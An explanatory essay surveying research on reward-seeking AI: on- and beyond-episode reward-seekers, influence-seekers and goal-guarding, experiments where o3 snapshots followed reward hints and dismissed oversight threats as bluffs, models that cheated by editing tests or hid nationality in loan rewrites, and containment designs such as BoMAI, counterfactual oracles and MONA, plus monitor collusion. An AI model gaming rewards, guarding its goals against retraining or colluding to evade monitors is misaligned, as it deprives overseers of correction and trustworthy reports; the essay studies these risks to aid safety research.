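The narrowest fitness-seeker in Mallen's essay cares only about the return on its current action, while an on-episode reward-seeker cares about the reward for the whole episode. Suppose a coding agent's first action is to write a program, with or without comments, and its second is to write a guide to the program. Leaving out the comments lets the agent finish the program slightly sooner but makes the guide much worse.

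| What the designer scores | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| The finished work, once | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The program alone | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The guide alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the designer gives one undiscounted score at the end, both actions have that score as their return. The agent that cares only about its current action and the on-episode seeker both add comments, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Language-model training usually works like this, so it usually gives no reason to expect one aim rather than the other.

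Now suppose the designer scores the program and the guide separately and credits each action only with its own score. The program scores 0.5 without comments and 0.4 with them, so the action-seeker leaves them out. An agent that wants the highest total for the task still adds them and gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The update reinforces leaving the comments out, so it favours the action-seeker.

Two scores alone don't produce this conflict. If the return on writing the program also included the guide's score, it would be 0.9 with comments and 0.6 without, and the two agents would agree again. Mallen points out that ordinary discounting needn't create conflict between an agent's actions either, because at each step the agent is content to leave later decisions to itself at the next step.

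By Mallen's definition, the program and the guide become two episodes once each has its own score. An on-episode seeker that treated them as separate episodes would also leave out the comments. The two aims lead to different choices only if the agent still thinks of the whole task as its episode, as its designer probably does.

Designers could encourage the narrower aim deliberately, for example by approving each action separately, as MONA does. They could also encourage it by accident if they use PPO, which limits how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Above some point, a higher return therefore brings no further reinforcement. In a simplified case, any return of 1 or more reaches the limit. A safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 15% of the time and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher average return, 1.5, but it reaches the limit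 less often, so training strengthens the safe action more.

An agent that wanted the highest expected return would gamble here and lose out to one that wanted to be reinforced. Mallen thinks it's also quite plausible that the agent would still care about return, but not much about its size. He finds return-seeking somewhat less likely if each action is a single token, although an agent could seek return out of habit, without calculating it every time.

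### Wanting influence

An influence-seeker wants to keep affecting what the model does. In the version Mallen discusses most, it wants to control what the model does after release, and it will give up reward if that helps. Developers who reject models for misbehaving could end up selecting for this motive. The motive could also remain in a schemer that has lost track of why it wanted to be selected.

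A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also give up reward on its current task, but it would do so to gain reward elsewhere, such as for other copies of the model. The table below shows how each agent would respond to a chance to give up one point, if every action has its own score and the agent regards the task as one episode.

| What the agent wants | Three points for a later action in the same task | Three points for another copy | Developers keep using the model |
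|---|---|---|---|
| Return on this action | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reward on this episode | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reward for every copy | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if it expects this to bring more reward |
| Influence after release | Accepts only if this helps it stay in use | Accepts only if this helps it stay in use | Accepts |

An influence-seeker usually looks about as far ahead as the process that selects it, for instance to the end of the model's time in use. Mallen would call an agent that wanted influence for decades a schemer, but he also describes how an influence-seeker could come to look further ahead. Once nobody is training a released model, it might only need to keep working well to stay in use, with little more influence to gain in the near future. A slight interest in later influence, which made no difference before, could then decide what it does.

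Real models are unlikely to fit any row exactly. Mallen expects mixed motives and lists several other variants. One agent might want its response to score higher than the others to the same prompt, which GRPO could encourage. Another might sincerely want to help its user but have learned in training that the user wants whatever earns reward. Telling that agent that the user wanted something else could change its behaviour, whereas an agent that wanted the reward itself would have less reason to change.

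After release, there may be no reward for any of these agents to seek. Mallen distinguishes two ways they might respond. One kind of agent always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against this, and tries to imagine how somebody might be scoring it. The other weights its desire for reward by how likely it thinks it is to be in training, so if it is 95% sure that it is not, its other motives mostly determine what it does. Training slightly favours the first kind, because the second tries less hard to get reward whenever it wrongly concludes that nobody is scoring it. But this pressure is weak if the agent is never as sure during training that nobody is scoring it as it will be after release.

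### How much counts as "me"

Whether a reward-seeker values reward given to another copy depends partly on whether it thinks of that copy as itself. A 2026 analysis on LessWrong argues that models may start reinforcement learning with a broad idea of who they are. Their training text usually treats an AI as a single named thing, as in "Claude wrote this", and rarely mentions that thousands of copies are running at once. Developers then often train a model to keep the same character in every conversation. When such a model first learns that it can aim for reward, it might naturally take "my reward" to mean reward for everything that shares its weights, or even for every model with its name.

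There is little direct evidence that agents seek reward for their other copies. In one transcript, a model that researchers had trained to exploit its reward had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploits. It looked for subtle ways to make the instructions worse, although nobody was going to use the classifier on its current episode. An agent that wanted later copies to keep earning reward by cheating would do the same. However, the researchers had built the model to show this kind of misbehaviour, and it might have undermined the instructions without considering any copy's score.

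Some models also show signs of a narrower identity. Claude 4.6 Opus occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which makes more sense if it thinks of itself partly as the copy in that conversation. A model may well have no settled view of what it is. It could treat "I" as the current copy when it writes about endings and as the whole model when it writes about its character, and reinforcement learning could strengthen whichever sense is active when it earns reward.

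### When copies can affect each other

If each copy of a model works alone in a sealed environment, training has little effect on whether the model seeks reward for one copy or for all of them. A copy can't earn reward for the others, so a model that cares about their reward acts the same as one that doesn't, except that thinking about other copies might waste some time. A model that starts out seeking reward for all copies could therefore keep that aim without hiding it.

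When episodes interact, an agent that seeks reward beyond its own episode can accept a lower score in that episode to raise the total. Suppose two copies of an agent, each in its own episode, work on different parts of one program. One copy can document its part for the other, which lowers its own score from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises the other's from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that seeks reward across both episodes writes the documentation because the total rises from 1.3 to 1.5. If each copy receives only its own score, the training update makes writing the documentation less likely.

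If both copies instead receive the average of the two scores, documenting raises each one's reward from 0.65 to 0.75, so the update reinforces documenting. The copies then share an episode, so an on-episode seeker would write the documentation too. According to the LessWrong analysis, developers will probably score the parts separately because this gives more precise feedback on each copy's work. That seems reasonable, but the predicted pressure against caring about other copies then depends on a choice that developers could make differently.

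Rewarding confessions separately has a similar effect. Suppose a model can earn 1 point by admitting to a trick, but expects developers to then close the loophole, so later copies would lose 1 point on each of 20 tasks. An on-episode seeker admits to the trick, but a beyond-episode seeker stays silent to protect the later copies' 20 points. It misses the reward for confessing, so training selects against it.

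An agent that seeks reward beyond its own episode could also lose reward by using part of that episode to make later ones easier, for example by leaving clues for the next copy or trying to influence the grader.

### Whether the broader aim survives

Penalizing a beyond-episode seeker's behavior could turn it into an on-episode seeker. It could also teach the agent to stop helping other copies during training so that it can keep its goal and act on it later. The LessWrong analysis calls this goal-guarding. The agent that turned down 50 later coins to avoid having its goal changed was doing the same thing.

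Several considerations make a change of aim more likely. Both kinds of agent already want reward, so training may only have to change the agent's idea of itself. Beyond-episode seekers also face more temptation than most agents with long-term goals. An agent that wants to fill the world with paperclips can't make many during training, so it loses little by waiting. An agent that wants reward for every copy may have a chance to get some in every shared project, and the update can penalize it each time it takes that chance. Some of these agents would also have no reason to protect their aim. An agent that cares about every copy's reward today but not about next month's loses nothing it values if training changes its aim by next month.

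On the other hand, any reward-seeker must already understand how its developers score it, which is much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires. If the broad aim appears first, it may be well established before training begins to penalize it. If only a small change separates the two aims, an agent could also drift from the narrow aim to the broad one after training. An on-episode seeker has little reason to resist a slight interest in other copies, because that interest barely affects what it does on its own task. Notes passed between copies might encourage the drift, and an agent that reflected on its goal might come to see the boundary between episodes as arbitrary.

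The writer of the analysis gives tentative personal estimates for reward-seekers in the near future:

| Type of reward-seeker | Estimate |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

On-episode seekers rank first mainly because near-future models probably won't be very good at goal-guarding, their idea of themselves is probably easy to change, and some of their training episodes will probably interact. These figures divide up the models that seek reward and don't estimate how many models will. The two broader types together get 45%, so the writer is far from confident that a reward-seeker would limit itself to its own episode.

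The numbers aren't based on measurements, but researchers could test one of the largest unknowns. They could train a model that openly helps other copies, penalize it for doing so, and then offer it a new way to help when it believes training is over. If it still helps, training has probably changed its strategy but not its aim.

### Reward promised for much later

Even an on-episode seeker might care about events years away if it thought they could affect its reward. Suppose a company keeps a record of an episode, and in ten years somebody raises its score and trains on the record again. An agent that wants "reward for this episode, whenever it comes" has a reason to care about this, while one that wants "reward for this episode by tonight" does not. Training may never have distinguished the two goals, because every reward the agent received came soon after it acted.

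Mallen mentions a speculative version of this problem. A fitness-seeker whose goal has no limit in calendar time might expect future AIs to take control of the world and then reward earlier AIs that had helped them. It might then behave much like a schemer, even though it wanted only reward. Mallen counts such an agent as a schemer when he compares the types.

If the agent doesn't discount later reward, a very uncertain promise could be enough to make it abandon its task. Suppose it can have 1 point now for doing the task properly, or a 2% chance of 100 points in ten years for doing something else. The promise is worth 2 points on average, so the agent takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the same promise is worth less than a trillionth of a point.

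The agent would also need some reason to believe that anybody would reward it for helping. Philosophers discuss this problem using Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will help only if the traveller will pay him in town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, and a driver who foresees this will leave without him. An AI that had already taken control would likewise gain nothing by rewarding those who had helped it.

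Mallen discusses the hitchhiker in connection with separate actions of one agent that might cooperate to seize control of its reward, but the reasoning also applies to promises between systems. In theory, he writes, reinforcement learning favours agents that don't reward their helpers afterwards. In practice, a system that controlled the rewards would give up almost nothing by sharing them, so even slight goodwill towards its helpers might be enough to make it do so. But if every agent expects a reward whether or not it helps, each does better by leaving the risk to the others.

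Carlsmith has suggested a related possibility, in which an agent believes that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards it during the current episode for helping AIs take control. Even an agent that cared only about the next few minutes could respond to that reward, since it would arrive at once.

All of this depends on beliefs that current training gives an agent little reason to act on. Rewards that arrive after training can't affect the training updates, so those updates can't reinforce responding to the prospect of them. The updates can't discourage that response either, unless designers include false promises of later reward in training and penalize agents for believing them.

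### Changing beliefs about the grader

The experiment in which snapshots of o3 kept or broke a promise is part of a larger study by Højmark and colleagues. Most of the study concerned choices where neither option is better, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers wrote documents about four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse.

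The documents had to cover both preferences because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models often assumed that the others agreed, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was trying to please. The documents described what each authority preferred but never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Each authority's preference had its own set of about 4,600 documents.

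Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, define the result as

grader gap = (rate of a feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers its opposite)

where the other authority always prefers the reverse. If the two copies use double quotation marks 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

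The researchers trained 36 such models from each of four snapshots of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had therefore made these snapshots more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

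Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one feature rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the first model had become more of a reward-seeker than the second.

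The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, but more recent models seem to have similar motives. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (Redwood Research, November 2026), Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt find that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their tasks because doing so raises their score.

A large grader gap can't show whether a model's aims stop at its own episode or extend beyond it. The documents describe what the grader rewards, and the model then produces work that such a grader might score. An agent would follow the grader's preference whether it wanted return on its action, reward on its episode or reward for every copy, because nothing in the task makes it choose between its own score and another copy's.

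The honesty test may be slightly more informative about influence-seekers. In that test, the grader wanted the task finished, while OpenAI's leadership, which presumably has more say over which models the company releases, wanted honesty. The late snapshot usually did what the grader wanted, which counts a little against influence-seeking. But an influence-seeker might also have broken the promise if it thought that leadership would never find out or that scores mattered more.

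Researchers could adapt the same method to test whose reward a model wants. They could train three copies of the model on different sets of documents, then give each copy the chance to leave a note at the end of a coding task. The first set would describe a grader that gives extra points to the copy that writes the note. In the second, the points would go to the next copy, and in the third, no copy would get any. An on-episode seeker would write notes only after training on the first set, and a beyond-episode seeker would write them after training on the first or the second. A model that writes notes from habit would do so in all three cases.

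### Odd numbers for reward

OpenAI researchers noticed that o3 reasoned increasingly about how it was being graded or overseen during its capabilities training. This happened in tests of alignment, tests of ability and games. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a very small task for studying the change. The model must give a number, and a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the user's instructions. The researchers counted how often the model followed the hint.

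A late snapshot followed the hint more often than an early snapshot or the released version of o3 did, across several wordings of the instructions. The model followed the hint when the field was called "reward" and, increasingly over training, when it was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". So the model wasn't simply acting on any odd detail in the prompt. The late snapshot also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read, and decoded it by reasoning alone.

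The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. The late snapshot still sometimes followed the hint, even when the prompt said that auditors would check nearly every response or that a human would read the model's reasoning after any violation. In the last case, the model often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff.

Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be careful with trends from tests like this one, which state the reward in the prompt. They used five such tests, including one with odd and even numbers, and also ran a version of their main experiment that put the beliefs in the prompt. The early snapshot sought reward more on two of the five tests, the late snapshot sought it more on two, and the two tied on one. The researchers suspect that later snapshots spend so much effort working out what a test is for that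 their final answers no longer clearly reflect their goals. The small task shows that some snapshots put reward ahead of instructions, but it is a less reliable measure of how much this tendency changed during training.

In the discussion of *A Toy Environment*, a commenter argues that only something close to an on-episode reward-seeker would follow the hint. Following it gains the model a single reward but openly shows its developers that it is misaligned, so an influence-seeker or a schemer would have too much to lose.

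One of the researchers replies that they can't tell what kind of agent it is. These snapshots had not had safety training, so the models had little reason to think that appearing aligned mattered. Developers were also unlikely to retrain the model's deeper aims over such a small offence. A model with a beyond-episode aim might have learned to pursue every reward without thinking about why, because this had worked so well in training. The researcher doubts that this model was pursuing a long-term plan, but only because it wasn't capable enough.

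The reply is convincing about what the test can prove. Suppose following the hint earns 1 point, and a beyond-episode seeker would lose 100 points if developers changed its aim. If it thinks following the hint has a 0.1% chance of leading to that change, its expected loss is only 0.1 points, so it follows the hint just as an on-episode seeker would. At a 5% chance, the expected loss would be 5 points and the two agents would act differently.

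A test could therefore separate them only if the model believed both that the reward was real and that taking it would probably lead to retraining. That is hard to arrange with a model like the late snapshot, which responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about what the researchers wanted it to think.

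## Using episode limits to restrain an agent

An agent that takes one point of reward even though its developers may retrain it for doing so isn't aligned, but it may be easier to contain than an agent with plans for the next decade. If it cares only about its current episode, a designer can try to ensure that no dangerous action benefits it before the episode ends. In some proposals, designers program this short-sighted aim into the agent. In others, they train the agent on short-term reward and hope that it behaves accordingly.

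### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence") and proved that, under certain assumptions, it would eventually have no use for power over the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the remaining steps of the episode all earn zero reward and finish before the door opens. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, which locks the door again.

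At step j of an episode with m steps (numbered from 0), the agent plans to maximize the expected value of

r_j + r_(j+1) + ... + r_(m−1)

which includes nothing from later episodes. The agent could persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then the operator has already given every reward it cares about. A ten-minute limit alone wouldn't achieve this, because an agent with an internet connection could change the outside world and profit from the change within ten minutes. The locked door ensures that the episode is over before the agent can affect anything outside.

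BoMAI has to learn how its world works. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent asks for such episodes more often when it expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent asks for the mentor's help less and less and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

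Safety is harder to prove, because it depends on what the agent comes to believe. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, whoever put it there. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence just as well as the belief that its reward is whatever the operator typed. But it would give the agent a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number.

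Cohen and colleagues therefore make such beliefs unlikely from the start. The agent gives each model of the world an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model can use while it simulates an episode. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory. A model that lets outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating one room. With β = 0.5, needing 20 more memory cells would cut a model's initial weight by a factor of about a million.

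The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true environment. If this holds, the probability that the agent eventually and permanently stops planning with dangerous models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The support for the assumption is thin. The paper's main evidence is that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

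The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes the same informal argument and acknowledges that the design isn't practical. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it.

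A designer could copy the room, but the proof would not apply to a neural network trained with REINFORCE or GRPO. BoMAI maximizes its reward in the current episode because it is explicitly programmed to. A trained network is not, and it may have learned a different goal.

BoMAI's answers could still do harm. The agent gains from convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct, and loses nothing if the answer causes damage after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator.

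### An answer that nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one influences investors and customers, which changes the profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. If an oracle forecasts 6, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 is right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy therefore teaches it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. A more capable oracle might find an answer that persuades its readers to give it control of its reward.

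Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the forecast automatically. Otherwise it shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

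where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't, F is the true outcome, o is the forecast and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there are readers. The oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which for this company is 6.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 invented companies with the same profit rule. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This was the intended result, because the network is meant to predict what would happen if no one saw the forecast.

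This design also depends on the oracle caring only about its current episode. If it wanted reward in later episodes, it could use a published answer to influence how people would score it next time. The design limits what people can ask. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may take the second's published answer into account, which restores the influence that hiding the answer was meant to remove.

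*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of causes and effects. The actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the answer is hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

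Sealed rooms and hidden answers don't suit an agent that has to write software or run a business. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, published the full method behind the Google DeepMind work that Lindner discussed with Filan. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return, r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + ..., while MONA favours the action that maximizes

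r_i + A_i

where A_i is an overseer's approval, meaning a judgement of how much the action is likely to help later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to. No later reward enters the calculation, so the agent can learn to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer already considers useful.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. With invented figures, its options for the first step might look like this:

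| First step | Reward now | Reward later | Approval | Ordinary return (γ = 1) | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Write tests that are trivial to pass | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Write no tests | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, short-sighted training without approval would favour writing no tests, and MONA favours the thorough ones. MONA does this even if the overseer doesn't recognize trivial tests as cheating, as long as they don't look more useful than thorough ones.

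Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps that would not work separately. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. For example, even with trivial tests ruled out, the agent could still copy the expected test answers into its program in the second step.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, both methods received the same rewards and feedback and differed only in how far back the algorithm credited earlier actions for later rewards.

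In the first environment, a real version of the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then the code. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the Gemini model learned to write correct but very simple tests, including sets of tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

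In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then used the difference to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on test applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's performance barely changed.

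The hidden signal did not depend on the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in much the same way. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality and that this tendency shaped the strategies it tried.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. It gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, so blocking the camera gives a higher score despite the extra steps. In a version with a small neural network, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera in 91.5% of runs and doing the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.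 MONA could also remove the camera trick from an agent that had already learned it.

### What approval can and can't replace

The results depend on keeping approval separate from outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result after a frozen model, one that training does not update, made the final decision. The agent was trained only on the first step, but it again learned to hide nationality in its tone, and the frozen model responded to it. The agent had no later reward to work for, but its approval depended on what the frozen model did later. If an overseer waits for every result and calculates approval from it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

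A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when its approval signal was noisy, but with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found no general rule that shorter horizons are safer or earn less reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. A short-sighted agent could also take the first step of a longer cheat because that step looked good by itself.

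Their narrower theorem on incentives shows that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action. The theorem concerns what training favours, so it doesn't rule out long-term aims from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a strong character of its own might pursue multi-step cheats that training never encouraged.

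MONA also limits how well an agent can perform. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the move's value would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought monitoring could still catch most cheating. They proposed it for stronger systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

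Real overseers will often be trained models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned estimate of the chance that an action belongs to intended behaviour, minus a learned estimate of the chance that it belongs to the camera trick. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned so little could easily fail to discover the trick as well, so the absence of camera blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

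### How far credit travels

MONA assumes that shortening the reach of reward changes how an agent behaves. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tested this directly. The models called tools to identify a hidden target, then gave an answer. Each tool gave uncertain evidence at a cost. The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible plan and compare each model's choices with those of several known rules.

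One of these rules, the knowledge gradient, scores the next piece of evidence only by how much it would improve an immediate answer. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the target is A rather than B, and a tool gives the right result 75% of the time. If the tool points to B, A is still more likely, so a single call can't change the answer and its score is zero. But two independent results for B would make B more likely. An agent that plans both calls would be right about 86% of the time, before costs.

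Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like the full-horizon plan. Models rewarded only for immediate progress behaved most like the knowledge gradient. The researchers then varied γ, which here sets how much credit an action gets for later progress. As γ rose from 0.5 to 0.7, behaviour went from being closer to the knowledge gradient to being closer to the full-horizon plan. The contrast between rewarding the final outcome and rewarding immediate progress also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model given the same problems in ordinary language.

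Scoring every step doesn't necessarily make a model short-sighted. Wu and colleagues also trained models on step rewards whose sum left the best overall plan unchanged, and these models still behaved most like the full-horizon plan. The method compares behaviour with a short list of candidates, so it can't identify the calculation inside the network, let alone what the model cares about. It does show that how far credit reaches can determine how far-sighted a model's choices are, at least on small tasks with known rules.

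Other researchers use short-range credit simply because it helps models learn. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a secret number by asking questions. Most of the reward for a question was the share of remaining candidates it eliminated, so cutting 100 candidates to 40 earned 0.6. They trained one version of the model with GRPO, which added up the rewards for the whole game and gave every question the same credit. ECHO instead compared each question's reward with the rewards for questions asked on the same turn in parallel games.

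With the same rewards, the ECHO model found the number in 45.3% of games and the GRPO model in 14.7%. Considering only the short term does little harm in this game because eliminating candidates now nearly always helps later. It does more harm in Wu and colleagues' task, where some evidence is useful only in combination. The games also lasted only about ten turns, and the software could calculate the remaining candidates exactly, which it couldn't do for open-ended research.

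*The Horizon Gap* suggests that algorithms trained on final outcomes may already do some of this step-by-step credit assignment implicitly, which would make the two approaches less distinct. Neither study tested whether short-range credit prevents cheating. Nath and colleagues' rewards depend on the answer to each question, whereas approval in MONA must not depend on results.

### Seizing reward before the episode ends

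An agent with a within-episode goal can still be dangerous during the episode. If its goal is reward and it finds a bug that lets it overwrite its own score, it has a strong incentive to use the bug. It may also behave well in tests for the wrong reason. In a simulated test, the real graders would give it a bad score for taking control of the simulated ones, so training rewards leaving them alone. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning could lead the agent to take control of the real graders, even if it has no aim beyond the current episode.

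Carlsmith accepts that such an agent is dangerous but considers it less dangerous than a schemer, especially when episodes are too short for it to take control of much. It may also be easier to catch. In the Redwood Research essay, Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system. A schemer would decline the offer, but an on-episode reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then retrain it.

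That works only if the model believes the offer, and it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it before it gets anything. If developers train models to behave well in such tests, a reward-seeker may learn not to believe such offers, or training may produce an influence-seeker instead. Honest tests are therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a model than for training it.

### When the episode is very long

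The argument from short episodes depends on how long the agent thinks its episode is once it has dangerous abilities. Mallen gives the example of an agent that is rewarded after building a single training environment. Such an agent would probably have too little time to take over anything important. But if it treats its entire deployment as one episode, seizing power could be a good way to earn reward on that episode.

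Long tasks already give agents more opportunity to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a gap measure to show how severely coding agents exploit their tests. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps, so longer tasks don't necessarily cancel out improvements in the models.

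*SWE-Marathon* (2026) studied software tasks that take agents many hours. On 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one run attempted an exploit. Several attempts took more than 30 steps, which suggests that a shorter limit would have prevented some of them. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None of the exploits earned reward, so better-protected tests also helped.

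Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps safely shorter than the time an agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Steps could be long for a weak agent but might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short. Dividing a month's work into one-hour steps helps only if training credits each hour separately.

### Cooperation among short-sighted agents

Short-sighted agents may achieve together what none of them could alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a list of safe answers. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 answers, but want an answer chosen from 1,024. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. The combined answer might be dangerous even if each part is harmless.

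The remedy is to score and shut down the first oracle before starting the second, so that the first can't gain from the combined message's effects. This is possible only if people can check half an answer by itself. Context swapping, which moves learners between environments so that they don't benefit from their own sacrifices, wouldn't solve the problem if both oracles earned reward from the same combined message.

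The same concern applies when a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. Mallen expects an on-episode reward-seeker to report the other copy's misbehaviour, because it cares about its own reward, not what happens to the other copy, whereas a schemer might keep quiet. This advantage lasts only while developers can recognize misbehaviour. If an attack is so subtle that nobody would reward the monitor for reporting it, the monitor has no reason to do so.

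The misbehaving copy could also offer to reward the monitor later for its silence. Mallen suggests that developers might set up monitoring software to delete the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody could later train on them with a higher reward. The monitor might still expect to be rewarded in some other way, so deletion makes a bargain harder but doesn't rule it out.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether two agents would cooperate while bidding against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could afford to bid more in half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns winning at a very low price. The researchers expected ordinary training, which counted reward across the whole series, to produce this arrangement, and MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents did try to cooperate, sometimes by signalling their limits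 through their opening bids, but they eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training setup, and the result doesn't show whether short-range training prevents cooperation.

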